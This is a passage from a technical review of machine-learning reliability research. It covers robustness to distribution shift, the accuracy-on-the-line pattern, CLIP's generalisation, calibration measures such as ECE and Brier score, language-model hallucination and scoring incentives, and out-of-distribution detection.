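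Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains, while the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. With a modern network, varied training images and careful tuning, ordinary training also beat the best published results on all four collections for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. They noted that the older methods might also improve with the same changes, so their result does not refute the earlier papers. But it leaves little evidence that the specialised methods caused the gains those papers reported.

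One of the seven collections, a set of coloured digits, shows why the methods disappointed. The link between colour and label differs from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore such unstable links, scored 51.8%, against 52.0% for ordinary training. When the researchers chose the settings using labelled images from the hidden domain, it scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The method can therefore work on the kind of shift it assumes, but tuning it requires labels from the new domain, which is then no longer unseen.

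DomainBed has a related weakness. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained networks. A network pretrained on a large collection of photographs may have learned something about the "unseen" domain before the experiment starts.

### Accuracy on the line

The pattern that Recht and colleagues had noticed turned out to be common. Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. R², which is 1 when a line explains all the variation between models, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Training a model for longer, on more data of the same kind or with different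 settings only moved it along the line.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had fitted the formula

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

This linear fit cannot hold everywhere, since it predicts below-zero accuracy on the new test for a model with 18% accuracy on the old one. Miller and colleagues therefore converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function used in randomised smoothing, which made the lines straighter.

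They also offered a simplified explanation. Suppose the examples of two categories form two round clouds of points, and a linear classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends on the distance between the clouds' centres, measured across the boundary, relative to the clouds' width. A shift then multiplies the distance by α and the width by γ, and also moves the centres in some random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so that movement hardly matters, and

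Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 87.5%, and one with 99% drops to 94.8%. The ratio is the same for every classifier, so they all lie on one line. An attacker who knows the classifier would move the centres straight across its boundary, and the rule would fail. The explanation fits the separate history of adversarial robustness, where two models with equal clean accuracy can differ greatly under attack.

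Taori and colleagues had already used such lines to separate robustness from general improvement. A model's *effective robustness* is its vertical distance from the line:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

An ordinary model that scores 80% on the old ImageNet test should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If a model with 80% on the old test scores 72% on the new one instead, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second model that scores 85% on the old test and 74.2% on the new one, exactly as the line predicts, has an effective robustness of zero, even though it makes fewer mistakes on the new test than the first model.

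By this measure, progress on ImageNetV2 up to 2019 came almost entirely from the general rise in accuracy. AlexNet scored 44.0% on the new photographs, and the model with the best score on the old test scored 72.2%, a gain of 28.2 points. The line predicts a gain of 29.3 points from the rise in ordinary accuracy alone.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 86 models intended to be more robust. Most of the techniques gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources, and success on artificially damaged images was at best a weak predictor of success on these photographs. Adversarial training helped models give consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, raising effective robustness by 6.7 points on one test. But it lowered general accuracy so much that the adversarially trained versions of one common network still scored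 8.5 points lower on those frames than the ordinary version.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts. The gains were small, between 1.1 and 2.1 points for three of the best models, and one network trained on 300 million images showed none.

### Where the line breaks

The tissue images have no line, and other cases where the line fails are harder to foresee. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their cloud model, in which the line holds only if the shift stretches the clouds equally in all directions.

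The models with the best accuracy on ordinary test data can even be the worst on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the training data is noisy and has many features irrelevant to the task. Intuitively, a model can fit mislabelled examples only by relying on irrelevant details, which does little harm until a shift changes those details.

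A developer can sometimes check without labels whether accuracy follows a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a strong line, agreement follows a line with the same slope and intercept, so the developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. In these experiments, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line on the tissue images and the wildlife photographs, so the lack of a line in agreement can warn the developer that the estimate may be unreliable. Like every method that works without labels, this one depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

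### What CLIP changed

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that was much more accurate on shifted data than earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Earlier classifiers had learned from photographs that people had sorted into fixed categories, whereas CLIP learned to match 400 million internet images with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the best match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

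*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports results on seven natural shifts, including sketches, artworks and video frames. A standard ImageNet network makes about five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet itself. Zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted data.

OpenAI's researchers then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier on top of it. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The model had learned patterns that held only in ImageNet. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), retraining the whole network on ImageNet also reduces its robustness, though some of the advantage remains.

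CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so the reason for its success was unclear at first. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated the effect of learning from language from that of the training images by training CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Learning from language was therefore not enough to make a model robust, and the variety of CLIP's training images became the suspected cause.

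### Robust, or familiar with the test

A model trained on many styles of image might learn what a dog looks like in general. Or it might have already seen the kinds of images that the tests contain, since sketches and paintings are common on the internet. OpenAI looked for copies of test images in its data and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But that search didn't count training images that were similar to the test images without being copies.

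Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also removed near matches. From about 200 million captioned web images in the public LAION collection, they deleted the roughly 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did, then trained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line predicts about 14% for an ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy. This suggests that near matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

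Several of the same researchers then found a gap in their own experiment. They had deleted near matches to all six of their test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 12 million, were still sketches, paintings or similar. A model trained on sketches of cats and horses has already been exposed to the style when it is tested on a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore trained a program to tell photographs from other depictions and used it to build a training set of 57 million images, nearly all photographs. CLIP models trained on this set did significantly worse on sketches and artworks. The researchers concluded that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalising to new kinds of images.

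The two experiments are compatible. CLIP does not need to have seen a close match to a particular sketch, but it benefits greatly from having seen other sketches. "Illusion" is a fair word for the 2016 question about inputs unlike anything in training, but it is too harsh as a judgment of usefulness, because a model trained on more varied data encounters fewer unfamiliar inputs. The benefit is limited to the kinds of images that are common on the web. CLIP's training data contained almost no images like the handwritten digits of MNIST, and it read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was largely confined to natural shifts.

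### Looking for images that no model has seen

Older tests such as ImageNet-C have also become weaker measures of accuracy on shifted data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, snowy and heavily compressed photographs in the LAION dataset, so the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C are no longer new to a model trained on such data. Scores on ImageNet-C had also begun to level off.

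They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with overlapping shapes, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad categories, producing more than 130,000 images. They then tested 58 vision models and the multimodal chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and models that had scored similarly on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new images.

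Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best models matched or outperformed the best of them. On earlier tests, people had usually done better than models, and here the models could not have trained on the same distortions. This is the best evidence for real generalisation, but the distortions are artificial, and Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to artificial changes did little to predict robustness to natural ones. LAION-C will also become less useful as a test if future training sets include its images, which are public.

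### Reliability tests that track general capability

If better models score higher on nearly every test, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice after greenwashing and measured how much opportunity there was for it.

They first gave each language model a single capability score. They collected results for 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across models. For chat models, the resulting capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy instead.

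Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on unaltered photographs that an earlier network got wrong | 97.9% |
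| ANLI | Accuracy on language questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Accuracy on text with typos, paraphrases and other alterations | 65.5% |
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration combined | 98.5% (images), 95.5% (language) |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 15.2% (images), 20.1% (language) |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resistance to requests for harmful content | −31.4% |
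| Projected gradient descent on ImageNet | Accuracy under attack, with changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 67.5% for chat models. ImageNet-A and ANLI therefore behaved like further tests of capability. So did AdvGLUE, whose correlation with capability was close to the 61.7% for the same tasks without the alterations. Resistance to gradient attacks and jailbreaks did not rise with capability, which is consistent with image defences and language-model safeguards having required separate work.

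Model size contributed to the gains in language models. Their scores on ANLI had a correlation of 86.1% with the computation used in training. But training computation grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so this correlation cannot separate the effects of the two.

The gains are still real. If a more capable model reads a blurred sign correctly, its users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues agree, and expect properties that track capability to keep improving as models do. But they object to crediting such gains to safety research, and want safety researchers to leave these problems to general progress and work on those that persist or get worse.

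That advice depends on the trend continuing and being fast enough. Models can stay on the line for years and still lose ten points of accuracy whenever their inputs change, as the best ImageNet models did in 2019. A correlation also describes only the models that exist when somebody measures it. In 2020, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well, but a year later CLIP was far above the line because its developers had changed the training data.

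## Experiments on calibration, from image classifiers to language models

A system that becomes less accurate on new data can still be safe to use if its confidence drops too, because users then know which answers to check. General progress has improved calibration less than accuracy. In the comparison of safety tests described above, calibration error was only weakly related to capability.

### How researchers measure calibration

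A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. Researchers sort its predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 48 of the first group right, so its accuracy there is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. It gets 26 of the second group right, so its accuracy there is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

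That figure doesn't show the direction of the errors. The model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and ECE counts both the same way. It also doesn't show whether the confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. The model got 74 of its 100 predictions right, so if it had stated a confidence of 0.74 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the confidence would not have distinguished one answer from another. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reported the Brier score, which would not be zero in that case.

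In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The example above scores 0.194, which splits into three parts:

0.194 = 0.1924 − 0.0054 + 0.0070

The first part is the score for stating 0.74 every time. The second is a credit for separating good answers from bad, which the model earns because its predictions at 0.9 were right more often than those at 0.6. The third is a penalty for miscalibration. The penalty exceeds the credit, so the model does slightly worse than one that always states 0.74. Correcting its confidence levels from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.65 would remove the penalty and lower the score to 0.187.

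A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. But the score also improves when the model becomes more accurate, which helps explain why Brier scores tracked capability almost perfectly in the comparison of safety tests.

The number of bins also affects the ECE. With too few bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions can fall into the same bin, where their errors cancel. Adding bins leaves fewer predictions in each, so accuracy can differ from confidence by chance alone. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions with confidence 0.8, its accuracy on them typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.13. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, within one group of networks, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

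### Overconfident networks and a simple repair

Small neural networks of the early 2000s usually produced well-calibrated probabilities, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer networks did not. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Most of the image and text classifiers in the study had ECEs between 4% and 10%.

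Training encourages overconfidence. The usual loss for an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising *p*. Going from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can do this for almost every training example, and it then gives similarly high probabilities to its predictions on new examples, where it makes more mistakes. In one training run, the loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept training.

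Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They did not claim to have shown that these features caused the worse calibration.

The best fix they found, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A network turns its score *z* for a category into a probability by dividing e^*z* by the sum of e^*z* over all categories. If the scores for cat, dog and ship are 4, 2 and 0, the network is 87% confident in "cat". Temperature scaling first divides every score by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 67%. The order of the categories doesn't change, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

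To choose T, a developer sets aside labelled examples that the network did not train on. A program tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on those examples, which takes a fraction of a second. This reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. A more flexible method, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers on CIFAR-100, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49% because it fitted the quirks of the few thousand examples set aside.

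By 2017, developers had a method that removed most of the calibration error on familiar data with little computation. Like basic conformal prediction, however, the method assumes that the examples set aside come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

### Calibration under growing shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails by comparing seven methods on images, text and online advertisements as they increased the shift in steps. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they made 80 altered versions of each test set by applying 16 kinds of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich at five strengths each.

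The simplest methods were an ordinary network and the same network with temperature scaling. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately on the same data, starting from different random parameters. If half of the networks give "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%, and the other half give the reverse, the ensemble gives each answer 50%. The networks' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar images, so the ensemble's confidence can fall on those images even when each network's confidence stays high.

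The table gives the median ECE across the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
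| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less well calibrated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling still helped on damaged images, but less when the damage was severe. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median calibration error by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. A temperature that suits clear photographs leaves the network too confident on blurred ones. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network did not bring the same gain, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. The main drawback is that an ensemble of five needs five times the computation for every prediction.

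Both methods did less well on the advertising data, where the task was to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement. The researchers simulated shift by replacing some entries with random new ones. Temperature scaling worsened the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median was 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's, although its Brier score was the best of all the methods. A correction tuned on unshifted data can therefore worsen calibration after a shift, and the ranking of methods depends partly on the measure.

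Results on small tests were also a poor guide to results on larger ones. A Bayesian method, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter, did best on rotated handwritten digits, but the team struggled to make it work on ImageNet. On bacterial DNA with unknown species mixed in, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

Later researchers tried to adapt temperature scaling to distribution shift. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), for example, extends it to data from several domains.

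### Better calibration from newer designs

Guo and colleagues' results had suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Both designs were still among the best calibrated after the team applied temperature scaling to every model.

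Within a family, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images, but in most families they were better calibrated on damaged images. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, but more slowly in the two new designs. The families also ranked much the same on natural shifts such as drawings and newly collected photographs.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Ovadia and colleagues that good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. But Ovadia and colleagues compared ways to repair a given network, while Minderer and colleagues compared network designs. Tuning a network's temperature on familiar images may do little for its calibration on unfamiliar ones, even if a better design improves calibration on both.

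The reason the new designs did better is less clear. Minderer and colleagues trained one older design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and the amount of data had no consistent effect on calibration. They concluded that the network's design mattered more. But that experiment used ordinary ImageNet test images, so it doesn't show whether more varied training data improves calibration under shift, as it improved CLIP's accuracy.

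They also asked which model a hospital, for example, should prefer if doctors review the cases on which the model is least confident. In their main example, one model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The more accurate model cost less overall unless doctors reviewed more than 70% of cases. This is unsurprising because its advantage in accuracy was about nine times its disadvantage in calibration, but the same held in the other model families they studied.

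### Language models before and after human feedback

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, its probabilities for the letters A to D show its confidence in each answer. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured the calibration of these probabilities on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 after pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text, and 0.074 after further training that included human feedback on its answers.

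Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss, −log *p*, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Feedback training instead rewards whole answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The GPT-4 result is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it on its own. However, in some studies feedback training also made models more truthful, as they were less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

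Most users of a chatbot see only its text, so several teams studied whether a model can state its confidence in words. In 2022, Stephanie Lin and two colleagues trained GPT-3 to state a confidence level with each answer to an arithmetic question. The levels were well calibrated on familiar kinds of question and moderately so on new kinds. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues simply asked models trained on human feedback for their confidence, and found that the stated levels were usually better calibrated than the models' underlying probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

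Distribution shift also remained a problem for language models. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds of task, they were still somewhat informative but poorly calibrated.

### Why language models guess

Even a well-calibrated language model will produce falsehoods (hallucinations). Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that after pretraining, the share of such facts a calibrated model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

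Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this argument to other errors. Their idea is that a model that produces only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so it must be at least as hard to produce them. They proved that

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term m is the model's error rate at sorting an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a well-calibrated model sorts 10% of the mix wrongly, at least 19.7% of its statements about birthdays are false. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it escapes the bound only because its δ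 is close to 1. It is a very bad model of ordinary text.

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The first scores 60 and the second 64. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the first would still score 60, but the second would score 28. In general, when the penalty for a wrong answer is *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 0% when *c* is 0, 50% when *c* is 1 and 75% when *c* is 3.

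Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. They think adding specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. The incentive they describe is real, but they do not show how much of the guessing it causes. Feedback from people who prefer confident answers could also encourage guessing.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

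In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The main score penalizes wrong answers by subtracting their percentage from the percentage of right ones. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-6 Astra led a later version of the leaderboard with a score of 44 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*).

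The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of questions the model answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined. The table compares leading models at their highest effort settings. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) for September, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for November.

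| Model | Original questions, September | Revised questions, October or November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% |

The rate depends on the questions. In October the company removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Argon's rate then fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved. The 15% was only slightly better than the 17% that Artificial Analysis listed for a version of Grok 4.20 on an earlier leaderboard, when GPT-5.5 led on accuracy.

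Argon and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same main score on the original questions, 42 and 43, but Argon answered 50% correctly and about 8% wrongly, while Astra answered 63% correctly and about 19% wrongly. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Astra. If the scoring deducted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Argon would be well ahead.

Newer models did not always guess less. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the revised questions correctly than Argon did, but it also gave more wrong answers, about 5 in every 100 questions compared with about 2 for Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on factual accuracy but guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that in November Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app.

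None of these rates is a calibration error, because the calculation does not use the model's confidence. A model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly with full confidence, then guess on the other 40 with a stated confidence of 5% and get 2 right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it attempted every question it got wrong. A second model might answer 50 questions correctly with a stated confidence of 60% and decline the rest. Its hallucination rate would be zero, but its ECE on the questions it answered would be 0.40. A low hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model knows much, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%.

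Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. These figures are too far from 50% to measure the same thing.

Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its general model ranking on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination. The second measure covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so each wrong answer affects it more than if it covered all questions. This helps offset its smaller weight. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest, an extra guess raises the combined score only if it is more likely right than wrong.

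Artificial Analysis (2026) scores confidence directly in a separate index for models that make routine decisions, such as extracting facts from invoices. Each right answer earns more than 50 points out of 100 and each wrong answer earns less than 50, with the exact score depending on the model's confidence. The formula matters because if points rose and fell in direct proportion to confidence, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best by claiming to be certain. The Brier score prevents this by squaring the difference between the model's confidence and the outcome.

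These tests do not compare calibration on familiar questions with calibration after a shift. Part of the decision index comes closest. It checks whether a model's probabilities stay consistent across several equivalent forms of 120 questions, with the options reordered or the question negated. These changes are much milder than the noisy and accented speech in the test that Amodei and colleagues proposed.

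## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Calibration tests assume that every input has a right answer among the options. A classifier of cats and dogs has no right answer to give for a photograph of an aeroplane, however well calibrated it is. Steinhardt raised this case in the second call under the heading of awareness, asking whether a system can identify "strange" inputs and then act conservatively. Nearly all the experiments address the first part of that question, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. What a system should do after detecting such an input depends on the application, and the standard benchmarks don't test it.

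### The highest probability as a warning

Two months before the Barcelona workshop, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The detector flags an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

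A classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is high on them, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to usually rank higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still.

The main measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 on three familiar images, and 0.90 and 0.60 on two unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, all except 0.90 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

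The baseline scored 95% at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 85% at separating handwritten digits from printed letters. It did worst on a program that labels each word's part of speech. The program had learned from newspaper text, and the baseline scored 61% at recognising weblog text as unfamiliar.

These scores overstate how well the method works, because Hendrycks and Gimpel counted only the familiar inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. A classifier tends to be unsure about familiar inputs it labels incorrectly, so a confidence threshold easily flags them as unfamiliar. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) calls this confusion an overlooked limitation of existing detectors.

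AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. The filter for Dietterich's stream insects wrongly rejected about one in five familiar insects and accepted about one in five unfamiliar ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 88%, which counts as "good" on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the system raises about 50 false alarms for every real one, even if it catches every unfamiliar input.

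### Raw scores, distances and sample outliers

To better detect unfamiliar inputs, some later detectors use the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. In the temperature scaling example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 made the network 87% confident in "cat". An image with scores of 14, 12 and 10 would get the same confidence, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. A detector that uses the highest raw score can tell the two images apart.

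Others measure distances inside the network. The last layer computes its scores from a list of numbers called features, and images of one category usually have similar features. A common method, the Mahalanobis distance, compares an input's features *f* with the average features μ_c of each category *c*:

distance = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary in each direction. Suppose the features of cats have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. An image 5 units from the average cat gets a distance of 25 in the first direction but only 0.25 in the second, where such deviations are normal. A simpler alternative measures how far the input is from the nearest training examples.

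Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer collects sample outliers, such as photographs of objects outside the classifier's categories, and adds a second term to the loss. This term is lowest when the network gives every category the same probability on an outlier, or 10% each for CIFAR-10. At test time the developer can use the 2016 baseline as before. The method needs outliers similar to the ones the system will receive in use, which developers can't always predict.

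### House numbers that looked more familiar than the training data

Generative models seemed to offer a more principled detector. They learn how common different images are rather than how to label them, and they give each image *x* a probability density p(*x*). A detector could then reject images with low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low density under a generative model can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers only 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over an image's 3,072 colour values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the typical density of a house number was about 2^3,300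 times that of a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse mistake of assigning higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation was that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with about the same average colour values but less variation around them. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, for example, density is highest at the centre, where every colour value is average and the image is plain grey. With so many dimensions, though, images drawn from the curve nearly always lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. Images that vary less than the training data lie closer to the centre and so get a higher density. As this account predicts, making photographs greyer raised their density.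 But the team's mathematical argument is approximate and covers a simplified version of Glow.

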